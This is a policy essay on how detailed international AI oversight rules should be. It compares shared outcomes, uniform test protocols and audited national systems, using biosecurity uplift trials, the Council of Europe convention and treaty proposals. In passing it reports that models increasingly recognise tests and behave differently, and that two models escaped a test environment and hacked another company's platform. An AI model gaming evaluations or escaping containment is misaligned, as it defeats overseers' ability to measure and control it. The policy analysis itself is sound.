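# Universal AI safety standards and national discretion in implementing them

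## What an international rule can fix and what it can leave to states

An AI oversight obligation is a duty on a state, or on developers through the state, to test, monitor, report on or be able to stop advanced AI systems. States that want such duties to apply across borders, a subject of diplomacy throughout 2026, must decide how much of each duty the shared rule should specify. They can set a shared outcome, which every state must achieve by its own means. They can adopt a uniform technical requirement, which prescribes the same test, threshold, format or procedure everywhere. Or they can agree on shared rules, let each state run its own system for applying them, and have outsiders audit those systems. These designs leave states different amounts of national discretion, meaning freedom to choose how they meet an international obligation.

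### Frontier models and the duties that apply to them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) defines the class by comparison, as systems that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced systems", so its membership changes whenever a better model appears. Legislators have tried to define it by a number, often the computing power used in training. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers can now also improve a model by spending more computing power while it works on an answer, which a training threshold may miss.

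Few countries make frontier AI models. Bengio and colleagues reproduce a count in which 64.5% of the notable AI models of 2024 came from the United States and 24.2% from China. A broad agreement would therefore bind a handful of states as hosts of frontier developers and most others as places where people use the models.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how safely it behaves. The simplest form is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with standard scoring. In red-teaming, people or automated systems look for ways to make the model misbehave. An uplift trial compares how well participants do with the model to how well others do without it. All of these methods can give misleading results. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly detect when they are being tested and behave differently. They also warn that a red team's failure to find problems does not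 show that the risk is low.

Several governments have founded AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced AI and study how to test it. Britain's grew out of its Frontier AI Taskforce, and the United States and Japan set up their own. Some have since been renamed. In 2024 a group of them formed what is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network), whose members have run joint tests of models. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) discusses involving such institutes in standard-setting. One reason to do so is that standards can give evaluations a comparable baseline, without which a regulator in London can learn little from a test passed in Tokyo.

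The main oversight obligations may require a developer to test a model before release, report serious incidents, keep the ability to shut a system down, and guard the model's weights (the numbers that training produces). Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

Existing law covers these duties unevenly. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, to assess and reduce systemic risks, and to report serious incidents. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares. Emergency shutdown is less well covered. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a November 2026 post for risk managers, reviews three proposals from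 California and Congress, none yet enacted, and objects that they do not define what evidence would trigger a shutdown.

### Result, method and checker

The result a state must achieve, the method it must use, and who checks are separate choices, though debates about global AI standards often conflate them. Under California's frontier AI law, SB 53, developers design their own risk management practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while public bodies verify their claims. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) presents this as a way to combine flexibility with independent accountability.

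States can also use different methods to pursue the same aim. Schuett and colleagues contrast a principle, such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure", with a rule that developers must evaluate their models for dangerous capabilities under a named protocol. They treat the two as ends of a spectrum and expect the right point on it to vary by requirement and change over time.

In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) list setting standards, helping states implement them and monitoring compliance as separate jobs for international bodies. They think the necessary jobs depend on the purpose. To harmonise regulation, they call for standards and help with implementation, but no monitoring. To manage geopolitical risks, they call for monitoring and control of inputs such as advanced chips, but no safety standards. For safe development and use,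 they call for standards and help with implementation, and list monitoring as a "maybe".

Separating results from methods matters most if different methods can reach the same result. The Bennett School's *AIxGeo Plural Pragmatism Report* (2026) argues that they can, and calls this functional equivalence. One of its examples is bias in AI systems, which the EU tackles through legal compliance and ASEAN, the Southeast Asian bloc, through voluntary standards and notices to users. The example supports the argument only if the two regions end up with similar amounts of bias. Checking this requires measuring bias the same way in both regions, which means that part of the method has to be shared.

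### One duty at five levels of detail

One example is a duty not to release, without safeguards, a model that gives serious help in making a biological weapon. Bengio and colleagues record that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used its Claude models "in ways that could support biological weapons development", in the words of CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026). States could write the duty in at least five ways. The doubling in the table is an invented figure.

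| Level | Wording of the international rule | What a state may still decide |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Bare goal | No developer may release, without safeguards, a model that gives serious help in making a biological weapon. | What "serious help" means, help to whom, compared with what, how to test for it, who judges |
| 2. Goal with a threshold | Help is serious if it at least doubles a novice's chance of success over that of a novice with only the internet. | What counts as success, and how to measure it |
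| 3. Threshold with a common measure | Success means completing a set of laboratory tasks that stand in for making a virus. | How many people to test, for how long, with which model settings, and how sure the result must be |
| 4. Prescribed test protocol | Every state uses the same tasks, numbers of participants, trial length, model settings and statistics. | Which body runs the test and how it supervises developers |
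| 5. Protocol under an international inspectorate | International inspectors run that protocol themselves. | Penalties, and any stricter national rule |

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) notes that many initiatives rely on voluntary commitments or broad principles, so much of what exists today resembles the bare goal. Under such a rule, a state could accept almost any evidence that the goal has been met, such as the trial in Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The company asked novices to plan the reconstruction of a virus, graded the plans against 14 indicators, and compared its own model, Beam, with Kimi K3, another developer's model. It concluded that neither gave material help, though the trial had few participants and one significant outlier. Reflection designed the trial to inform a judgement of marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what is already available.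 If a state accepts that baseline and each developer compares its model with the most recent release, the help models give can grow with each release without any single increase looking serious.

A threshold removes that option by fixing the comparison. It also has to specify whose success counts, and the choice of novices is debatable. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that people with basic university training in biology may benefit more than novices, since they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. A threshold for novices might then clear a model that is dangerous when people with more training use it. No common threshold currently exists for either group. The company results collected in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) are self-assessments, each made against the company's own threshold.

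Two experiments show how much the measured benefit of AI to novices in biology depends on how it is tested. Both compared novices using AI models from around mid-2025 with novices who had only the internet. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had 153 people with little laboratory experience spend eight weeks in a real laboratory on tasks that together modelled building a virus from a known genetic sequence. Of the participants with AI, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) set problems that could be solved at a computer, and novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it.

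If the doubling threshold were applied to these results, a state that measures laboratory work would find no doubling and allow the models to be released, while a state that measures answers at a computer would demand safeguards. Both would be complying with the same rule. The pattern extends beyond these two studies. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* describes a persistent gap between layers of the problem: large gains in access to information, smaller ones in design, and low and uncertain gains in carrying out the whole chain of work.

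Even if states agreed on laboratory work as the measure, they would still argue over the trial by Hong and colleagues, because only nine people finished the core tasks, four with AI and five without. The ratio between the two groups' success rates could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial neither proved a doubling nor ruled one out. A regulator who forbids release only when a doubling is proven would therefore permit it, while one who permits release only when a doubling is ruled out would forbid it.

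A prescribed protocol would settle in advance how many people to test, which conclusion to draw when results are uncertain, and whether to switch off the filters that block dangerous requests, as was done in the laboratory trial. It would also have to cover scaffolding, the surrounding software that lets a model plan and use tools, since this can make a system much more capable than the model alone.

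That precision takes a lot of work. The laboratory trial took 39 four-hour sessions, and its result was soon out of date. Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues reviewed the participants' transcripts for *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (2026) and found that the mid-2025 models had often given wrong advice, and that models from 2026 did better. A protocol can be reused on later models, but a result for one model is weak evidence about its successor. Developers' own tests avoid some of this work, but their results are harder to compare. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI's description of an internal test built on 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics. Another government could not repeat that test without access to the same private data.

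At the fifth level, a different tester applies the same protocol. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation an IAEA for AI an NPT for AI*, sketches a route to an international AI agency that would begin by running frontier evaluations, develop the Network, agree safeguards through the AI summits and only later monitor compliance. Ho and colleagues expect adequate monitoring across major geopolitical divides to be very difficult, although they think the great powers might share an interest in the safety of advanced systems.

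Even the last row of the table does not specify which safeguards are good enough. The added details all concern the finding that a model is dangerous, not what the developer must then do about it, which leaves a large gap. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. Two states could run the same tests, reach the same findings and still accept very different safeguards. A rule meant to be uniform in effect would need to specify safeguards in similar detail.

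The table also changes the method and the checker together for simplicity, but they can vary separately. For example, an international body could check states that work under a threshold and choose their own tests. It would examine whether each state's system reliably catches dangerous models, and leave the testing to national authorities. Jurisdictional certification, in which an international body approves a state's whole regulatory system instead of each company or model, follows this pattern.

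International lawyers have older terms for part of this choice. An obligation of result requires a state to achieve an outcome, and a state that fails is in breach however hard it tried. An obligation of conduct usually requires a diligent effort, so a state that made the effort is not in breach if harm follows anyway. The UN's International Law Commission for a time used "conduct" in another sense, for duties that dictate the particular steps a state must take. EU law draws a related distinction between directives and regulations. A directive binds member states to a result but leaves the form and methods to them, whereas a regulation applies directly in every member state. A regulation can still impose a fairly open duty. The AI Act, for example, is a regulation that requires model evaluation without specifying a particular protocol.

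### When an issue belongs at the international level

Many issues do not need an international rule. *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?* (Dennis, Clare and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons why states might want one: cross-border harm, regulatory arbitrage, uneven capacity and interoperability. Some of these reasons favour a more detailed rule than others.

Cross-border harm is the most direct reason for an international rule. People in one country can use a model developed in another, so misuse or accidents can do damage far from the developer. Ho and colleagues conclude that national regulation may fail to manage the risks even within a state's own borders. This is a reason to secure the result in every country that hosts a capable developer, but not to prescribe how each country does so.

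Regulatory arbitrage means moving an activity to the state whose rules are weakest. United Nations University warns of a race to the bottom if international frameworks, national rules and industry standards keep developing separately. Governments feel this pressure as well as firms, because a state that believes others are not adopting comparable measures may hesitate to slow its own developers. The remedy is for states to adopt similarly strict rules. To do that, they need at least a common threshold and, given the results of the two biology experiments, probably a common measure too.

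It is less clear whether uneven capacity favours detailed international rules or national discretion. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), written by a largely Chinese group with foreign contributors, lists differences in governance capacity as an obstacle to cooperation. A ministry with no staff able to run an evaluation gains little from the freedom to choose a method, and might prefer a ready-made protocol. But detailed standards also burden weaker countries. *Position* (2026), which favours common technical protocols alongside national law, concedes that standards can entrench large companies and shut out firms from poorer countries unless they are open and cheap to implement.

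The strongest argument for common methods is interoperability. *Position* argues that without harmonised technical standards, one jurisdiction may class a system as low risk while another classes it as high risk, leaving the developer to pay for duplicate assessments. However, there are looser remedies than a single protocol. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, mentions aligning definitions and risk categories, as well as mutual recognition, under which states accept each other's approaches without making them identical.

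Dennis and colleagues applied the four reasons to nine policy areas. They found strong benefits from international governance in model evaluations, incident monitoring, risk management protocols, oversight of companies that supply computing power, and content provenance (where a piece of content came from). The benefits were lower or mixed for data privacy, data provenance, chip distribution and bias mitigation. The Centre for Future Generations, a partner in the study, would leave those four areas to national governance or to lighter international arrangements. Testing and incident reporting are therefore among the areas with strong benefits. Shutdown and the security of weights are not among the nine areas, so the case for international rules on them has to rest on the four reasons alone.

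A strong case for an international rule does not settle how detailed the rule should be. International coordination has drawbacks, and more detailed rules tend to make them worse. Bengio and colleagues include among these drawbacks limits on sovereignty, less room for regulatory experiments, and long negotiations between countries with different priorities. A state that agrees only to a goal gives up little sovereignty or room to experiment, but if it also accepts a prescribed protocol, it loses the chance to try a better test at home when nobody is sure which tests are good.

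## The case for shared outcomes and national methods

Supporters of shared outcomes want an international rule to set what every state must achieve and let each state decide how. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, took this approach in its Framework Convention on AI. Under a general principle of human rights law, which the treaty's explanatory report applies to AI, states may choose the "ways and means" of meeting their international obligations as long as they achieve the required result (Council of Europe, 2024). The report calls this "an obligation of result and not an obligation of means".

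Four arguments support letting states choose how to reach shared outcomes. Legal systems and regulators differ, so one method will not suit them all. Methods written into a treaty become outdated. Regulators who work in different ways can learn from one another. Different tests also catch different faults.

### Different legal systems

The drafters gave parties a "margin of flexibility" because their "legal systems, traditions and practices" differ. A party can pass a law on AI, apply its existing discrimination or data protection laws, rely on court decisions and official guidance, or agree on rules with industry. The drafters assume that states are "best placed to make relevant regulatory choices" because they know their own legal, political and economic circumstances.

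The largest AI powers regulate AI differently. *Global AI governance* (Roberts, Hine and colleagues, 2024) describes the EU as putting new regulation first, the United States as more laissez-faire, and China as combining industry self-discipline with targeted legislation. A treaty that required every state to license AI developers might need a new statute and a new agency in one country but only a ministerial order in another.

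This is a good reason to let states decide who supervises developers, with what powers and penalties, and how a developer can appeal. It is a weaker reason to let them choose their own tests, because how much a model helps a novice make a virus does not depend on the legal system of the country that tests it. A state could keep its own regulator, courts and penalties and still run the same test as its neighbours.

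### Methods that go stale

Treaties take years to negotiate and bring into force. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) gives the example of the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, which took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. Agreement takes longer with more participants. In 1947, 19 countries needed eight months to agree a 26% cut in tariffs, while 125 parties needed 91 months to agree a 38% cut in the trade round that began in 1986. Cihon and colleagues expect agreement on AI to be hard because a few states have far more at stake than the others and companies know more than governments.

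Test methods can become obsolete much faster than that. Newer models soon overtook the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, and a treaty that prescribed its tasks and settings might have been out of date before any parliament voted on it. The Council of Europe began studying a possible AI treaty in 2019 and adopted the text in May 2024, and ChatGPT came out in between. The treaty's drafters kept the principles general so that states could apply them in "rapidly changing contexts". They also chose not to include a fixed list of the stages in an AI system's life, since the stages might change.

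However, this only counts against putting methods in the treaty itself. States could put them in an annex and let a technical body update it without a new round of ratifications. Cihon and colleagues list periodic renegotiation and sunset clauses (expiry dates for rules) among the ways to keep an international regime adaptable, and conclude that an institution's brittleness depends far more on its design than on how centralised it is. An annex would still become outdated if the technical body were slow, or if states refused to let it change their obligations without their consent.

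### Learning from other regulators

The two biology experiments described earlier show how regulators can learn more by comparing results from different methods. Regulators might have expected a similar gain in the laboratory if they had seen only the computer-based results, or missed the gain at the computer if they had seen only the laboratory trial.

The Council of Europe convention encourages this kind of learning. It calls on parties to set up controlled environments where developers can test systems under official supervision, and its drafters suggest that regulators could use these environments to try different approaches. Parties must also exchange information about significant risks, including those found in research.

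Research on international institutions gives this argument some indirect support. Roberts and colleagues favour strengthening the loose collection of bodies that already work on AI over founding a powerful new one, partly because this allows the flexibility that a fast-moving technology needs. Cihon and colleagues are less sure. They think a fragmented system may organise itself or may be inadequate, and they recommend monitoring it to find out which. One of their examples of inadequacy is the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer but encouraged the use of hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases, as substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals. It took decades and an amendment to resolve the conflict. But both papers are mainly about how many institutions should govern AI, not how detailed the rules should be. Either a central body or a group of separate ones could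 adopt detailed rules or open ones.

States still need some shared measures, because they can learn from one another only if they publish comparable results. This kind of learning works best when mistakes do little harm. If a state discovers that its method was poor because a model has helped someone cause a mass-casualty attack, it has learned too late to prevent that attack.

### Three tests or one

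If different tests catch different faults, using several makes it less likely that all of them miss a danger. Suppose a dangerous model must pass tests in three states before its developer can release it, and each test misses the danger one time in five. If the tests are independent, so that a miss by one doesn't affect the chance of a miss by the others, the chance that all three miss is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 0.8%. If the three states rely on one shared test, the chance is 20%, which is 25 times higher. Cihon and colleagues make a similar point about institutions, that a decentralised system fails as badly as a central one only if all its parts fail at once.

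Real tests are unlikely to be independent. Testers in different countries may use the same benchmarks and read the same research, and some models may be able to defeat every test in the same way. Bengio and colleagues found that models increasingly detect when they are being tested, and a model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test could pass in all three states.

To see how much this matters, let *c* be the share of dangerous models that fool every test, and suppose each test misses a share *q* of the remaining models, independently of the other tests. To keep each test's overall miss rate at 20%, *c* + (1 − *c*)*q* must equal 0.2. The chance that all three tests miss a dangerous model is then *c* + (1 − *c*)*q*³.

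| Share of dangerous models that fool every test | Chance that all three tests miss |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.8% |
| 2% | 2.6% |
| 5% | 5.4% |
| 10% | 10.1% |
| 20% | 20% |

If only one dangerous model in twenty can fool every test, the combined miss rate is almost seven times the figure for independent tests. That is still well below 20%, but more tests of the same kinds would barely improve it, because the rate cannot fall below 5%. A state therefore adds much more protection by using a test that fails for different reasons than by running its own version of a neighbour's test.

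The gain also exists only if a model needs every state's approval. A regulator normally controls only its own market, so a developer that fails in one state could still release the model in the other two. If a single approval is enough to make a model widely available, each additional test gives a dangerous model another chance to pass. To get the 0.8% figure, states would have to agree that a refusal by any one of them blocks release everywhere. Many governments would probably find that harder to accept than a common test.

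Requiring a model to pass every test also blocks more safe models. If each test wrongly fails 10% of safe models, three independent tests would together block 27% of them.

The calculation supports using varied tests, but varied tests don't require national discretion. An international protocol could prescribe three different tests and achieve the same 0.8%, while states that are free to choose might all copy the cheapest test. Supporters of discretion can reply that governments working separately are more likely than one committee to arrive at different methods. That seems plausible, but it depends on several states having the expertise to design their own tests.

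### The Council of Europe convention

The Framework Convention is the closest existing treaty to this design, although it concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and is not specific to frontier models. Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, traces the choice of a loose "framework" treaty to a 2020 feasibility study. The study gave three reasons: detailed obligations could be premature, states would be more willing to accept a looser text, and rigid rules might obstruct innovation.

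The treaty that the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature in Vilnius requires each party to "adopt or maintain" measures that put principles including transparency, accountability, non-discrimination, privacy and reliability into effect. Each party must also make remedies available to people whose rights AI systems violate, and must have measures for identifying and reducing risks. These risk measures should require testing, "where appropriate", before a system's first use and after significant changes. The treaty does not prescribe a test, a threshold or a format for documenting risks.

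Some of these duties are weaker than the phrase "obligation of result" suggests, because their wording requires an effort more than a result. Parties must "ensure" that AI activities are consistent with human rights obligations, but they need only adopt measures that "seek to ensure" that nobody uses AI to undermine democratic institutions. They take measures to promote reliability "as appropriate".

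States have the most discretion in how they deal with private companies. A party must apply the convention to its public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. For other private actors, which would include frontier developers in most of their business, the party must "address risks and impacts" and declare how it will do so. It can either apply the convention's principles and obligations to them or take "other appropriate measures", which can be voluntary according to the explanatory report.

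Parties are already using this choice in different ways. According to the declarations in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, Norway will apply the principles and obligations to private actors, the EU will do the same through the AI Act, and Ukraine has opted for other appropriate measures. The Swiss government's *Digital Switzerland Advisory Board* (2026) reports that officials and advisers met in Bern in February 2026 and discussed voluntary declarations by industries, codes of ethics and standards. Switzerland also plans to change its laws. Even so, the treaty would allow one party to bind companies by statute and another to rely largely on companies' voluntary commitments.

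Negotiators loosened the treaty's text during drafting. Stoyanova found that early drafts covered public and private actors alike and gave people specific rights, such as a right to human review. Both provisions were gone by July 2023. According to CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*, the Council of Europe's own Parliamentary Assembly regretted that the final text "does not cover to an equal extent public and private actors". In Stoyanova's view, abstract wording does not necessarily weaken the obligations, because parties must still comply with human rights law. She also finds it hard to distinguish clearly between the two options for private actors.

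The convention has large exemptions. A party need not apply it to activities that protect its national security interests, if they comply with international law and respect democratic institutions. The convention does not cover national defence, or most research and development on systems not yet available for use. A state could therefore comply in full without requiring a developer to guard the weights of an unreleased model or test it for dangerous capabilities during training. It might also treat the most worrying capabilities as a national security matter.

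The convention relies on reports and discussion for follow-up and does not provide for international inspectors. Each party must report to a Conference of the Parties within two years of joining and periodically after that, in a format the conference decides. The conference can discuss problems, recommend how to interpret the treaty and help settle disputes. Each party must also have an independent body at home with the powers, expertise and resources to oversee compliance.

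By June 2026 the convention had 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Canada but not China, according to the Council of Europe (2026). In mid-October the Dutch Treaty Database still listed only one ratification, by the EU on 15 May 2026. The treaty needs five, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, and the EU's does not count towards those three. Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first 'binding' treaty on AI and human rights* explains that the treaty then enters into force after a further three months. The convention therefore could not have been in force at the start of December 2026, even if four more ratifications had arrived the day after the October listing.

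This record only partly supports the idea that looser rules attract more states. The convention's flexibility may have helped it win signatures from countries with very different approaches to AI, but two years later no individual state had ratified it. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, from ENSURED, a research project on global governance, concludes that the treaty's value will depend on ratifications beyond Europe. Those look difficult to secure while the United States rejects new global structures for governing AI. Cihon and colleagues describe a similar earlier disappointment with the Paris Agreement on climate change. Negotiators weakened it so that the United States could join without a Senate vote, but US participation proved temporary.

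### Can an outcome be specific enough?

The main objection to shared outcomes is that a state can interpret a vague goal to fit what it already does, and then claim to have complied. Roberts and colleagues give the example of fairness, a principle every G20 member supports. They say the EU implements it by banning facial recognition, while China, in the name of social stability, allows facial recognition systems that recognise people's ethnicity. The EU's final law bans only some uses of the technology, but the two policies still differ greatly. A vague goal can also lead to very little action. All 193 UNESCO member states adopted a recommendation on AI ethics in November 2021, but by March 2023 fewer than a quarter had worked with UNESCO to implement the policy tools it proposed.

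UNESCO's recommendation was voluntary. The convention will bind its parties once it is in force, but a binding duty does not solve the problem if each state decides what the duty means. Parties judge for themselves whether an AI system has a "significant" effect on human rights and which uses of AI are incompatible with those rights, so they have discretion over the result as well as the method.

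Supporters can reply that outcomes can be made specific. The convention's drafters wanted risk assessments to follow a methodology with "concrete and objective criteria". A safety case is one way to specify a safety outcome. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given context. It consists of a claim, evidence, and an argument that connects them. For biological weapons, the claim might be that a model does not double a novice's chance of making one. The evidence might come from a trial, and the argument would explain why the trial's tasks are a good substitute for making a real weapon. A regulator could reject the case if any of these parts failed, whichever test the developer had chosen.

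This reply works only if states also agree on some definitions first. Lee and colleagues warn that without standard terms, safety claims from different organisations cannot be compared, because two teams may mean different things by a "robustness claim".

States cannot reliably judge their controls by waiting to see whether harm occurs. If a state's controls left a 5% chance of catastrophe every year, it would still have about a 60% chance of getting through ten years without one, so a clean record would be very weak evidence that the controls worked. For rare and severe harms, a shared outcome must be measurable before the harm occurs, such as how much a model helps a novice. States that agree on such a measure give up the freedom to define success for themselves, but they can still choose how to supervise developers, which safeguards to require and how to punish violations.

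## The case for uniform technical requirements

Advocates of uniform technical requirements would leave states much less choice than they have under rules that set shared outcomes. They worry mainly that one careless state can harm all the others, and that under a looser rule nobody would notice the carelessness in time. They add that identical rules stop developers from seeking out lenient states, let governments rely on each other's tests, help states with few experts and save developers money.

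### The weakest link

Suppose ten states host frontier developers, and each has a 1% chance per year of a lapse that harms everyone, such as the theft of a dangerous model's weights. If the lapses are independent, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%. If one state becomes careless and its own chance rises to 20%, the chance of at least one lapse rises to 1 − (0.99⁹ × 0.8), or 26.9%.

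| Yearly chance of a lapse in each state | Chance of at least one lapse |
|---|---|
| 1% in all ten | 9.6% |
| 1% in nine, 20% in one | 26.9% |
| 0.1% in nine, 20% in one | 20.7% |
| 1% in nine, 10% in one | 17.8% |
| 3% in all ten | 26.3% |

The nine careful states can do little about this at home. Even if they cut their own risk tenfold, the joint chance falls only to 20.7%, and it can never fall below the careless state's 20%. Halving the careless state's risk would reduce the joint chance more. A careful government therefore has good reason to accept a common protocol slightly worse than its own, if that is what it takes to get the careless state to adopt it.

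The last row of the table shows a risk for the same advocates. A uniform rule that left every state at 3% would be almost as dangerous as one careless state among nine careful ones, and negotiators could end up with such a rule if they settle for whatever the least willing government will accept.

The arithmetic supports a high minimum standard but not identical methods, since a state that reaches 1% in its own way protects its neighbours just as well. The case for identical methods depends on the further claim that other states cannot otherwise tell who has reached the minimum. A careless state will rarely admit it, and if the standard sets only a goal, such a state can choose a lenient test and report success. A missing or altered step is much easier to spot when every state has to run the same protocol.

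Common methods could also reduce the joint risk by making failures coincide. If all ten states used one procedure that failed everywhere in the same 1% of years, the chance of at least one failure in a given year would be 1%, compared with 9.6% if the states failed independently. The earlier calculation about independent tests favoured variety because a dangerous model had to get past every test, whereas here a single lapse is enough to cause harm. Real lapses would only partly coincide, since theft depends partly on local guards and staff.

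Uniform technical requirements suit a risk if one lapse is enough to cause the harm, the harm can reach any country, and other states cannot stop it at the border. Stolen weights that help someone start a pandemic meet all three conditions. An AI system that escapes its developer's control could too. In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The incident spread from one company's test to another company's live systems, though it did not harm everyone.

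The weakest-link argument fits other risks less well. The damage from an AI-assisted cyberattack depends partly on the victim's defences, so a well-defended country suffers less from its neighbour's mistakes. Biased hiring software mostly harms people in the country that allows it, so one state's lax rules barely change the risk elsewhere. Most states also have no frontier developer or large data centre at present, so they add almost nothing to the joint risk from training, though that could change if developers moved.

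### Relocation, comparison and cost

Belfield worries about a "compute haven", which would use weak rules to attract AI training as a tax haven uses low taxes to attract profits. But moving a frontier project is hard. Belfield estimates that the largest training run of 2030 could need five gigawatts of power and tens of millions of advanced chips, so a haven would need money, electricity and access to chips. Belfield mentions the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as large chip importers without an effective frontier AI regime. The threat of relocation may matter more than relocation itself, because a government that fears losing an industry may weaken its rules before any company leaves.

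A more immediate problem is that test results are hard to compare. *International Agreements on AI Safety* notes that changing the wording of a test's prompts can significantly change a model's score. It adds that safety institutes may be able to run the most intrusive tests only on models developed in their own country, because these tests require security clearance and access to a model's inner workings. Most states would therefore have to rely on a foreign institute's results for the models their citizens use. If the institutes followed one protocol, a state could at least know what it meant for a model to pass a foreign institute's test.

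Staffing is a problem even in rich countries. The EU's AI Act divides enforcement between a central AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, and national authorities, which supervise many other systems. Member states had until August 2025 to notify the Commission of a single contact point for market supervision. Only eight had done so by March 2026, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Governments that struggle to name a contact point are unlikely to design their own tests for biological weapons risks. They could use a common protocol but would still need staff to run it. *International Agreements on AI Safety* cites researchers who recommend regional institutes for states that lack the expertise.

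A single rulebook would save developers money. Belfield expects companies to resist giving slightly different information to a dozen governments, or waiting through many rounds of tests that produce the same evidence. As a safety argument, though, this is the weakest of the five, since Belfield counts only five to ten companies at the frontier and thinks compliance would cost them a small fraction of what they spend on development. The stronger point is that testers are scarce, and near-identical trials would waste their time. The eight-week laboratory trial described earlier had 153 participants, so ten governments that each wanted their own version would need 1,530.

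### What the most prescriptive treaties would fix

Most proposals for binding agreements start from a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which special duties apply. This computation is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. *International Agreements on AI Safety* collects proposed thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range. By Belfield's figures, the lowest would have covered GPT-2, a weak language model from 2019, while the highest would have barely covered GPT-4.

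*International Agreements on AI Safety* proposes a "conditional AI safety treaty". Above the threshold, safety institutes or other public bodies would test models during development, with access to their inner workings. Auditors would also examine each developer's security, risk management and safety culture. Developers might have to present a safety case showing that risks stay below quantified levels. If the institutes found a risk unacceptable, the state concerned would have to make the developer pause. Cloud companies would verify each customer's identity and report how much computing power each customer uses, and inspectors could visit data centres. The treaty would ideally cover military as well as civilian models, and both the United States and China would need to take part for it to be effective.

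Belfield explores four institutions: regulation within each country, a joint project by the United States and its allies to train frontier models, an International AI Agency, and a Secure Chips Agreement. The last two would set common rules for states. The agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would write common safeguards and check whether companies and facilities follow them. It would start by comparing companies' published documents with their promises, and might eventually send auditors into data centres. Members of the chips agreement would enforce the safeguards by refusing to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state that the agency had not found compliant. They would also give each chip a unique identity, record its transfers in a registry, and later require hardware that can confirm the chip's location. A state could not get around the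 export limits for long by stockpiling chips, because companies need each new generation to stay competitive.

| Design | The same for every state | Left to each state | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional treaty | The compute threshold and how to calculate it; audits of models, security and governance; reporting by cloud companies | Enforcement, including ordering a pause | The threshold's value, the tests, and how much risk is unacceptable |
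| International AI Agency | Safeguards for risk assessment, evaluation and information security; outside monitoring | National law, approval of training runs and releases, penalties | The content of the safeguards, which members would agree in stages |
| Secure Chips Agreement | Chip identities and registry; a ban on large exports to non-compliant states | National law and enforcement, if they satisfy the agency | How many chips count as a large quantity |

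These designs all standardise the trigger, the type of audit and the consequences, but leave technical bodies to fill in the rest, including the details of the test protocol. This makes them less likely to become outdated than detailed treaties, but it also postpones the hardest disagreements. The conditional treaty, for instance, has no rule for when two institutes disagree about the same model.

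States have less discretion than the table may suggest. Under the conditional treaty, the institutes decide whether a pause is needed, and the state carries it out. Under Belfield's plan, a state writes its own law but loses access to chips if the agency finds the law or its application inadequate. A country with ambitions in AI would therefore have little choice but to meet the agency's requirements.

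The two plans differ most in membership. Belfield thinks an agency of US allies without China is more likely than one that includes it, partly because of American fears of espionage and Chinese objections to chip export controls. Under the weakest-link argument, China's absence would be a serious gap, since it is the second-largest producer of notable models. The chip agreement might slow developers outside the group, but it would not bring them under the safeguards. Belfield also acknowledges that the agreement would encourage smuggling and more efficient training methods, and that excluded states might see it as unfairly dividing countries into those allowed a technology and those denied it.

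### The European Union's rules for general-purpose models

The EU is the best regional test of this approach, but an unusually easy one because its members already share courts, a market and a Commission that can fine companies. Under the AI Act, all providers of general-purpose models must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. Providers of the most advanced models must also address risks such as cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control, as Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) sets out.

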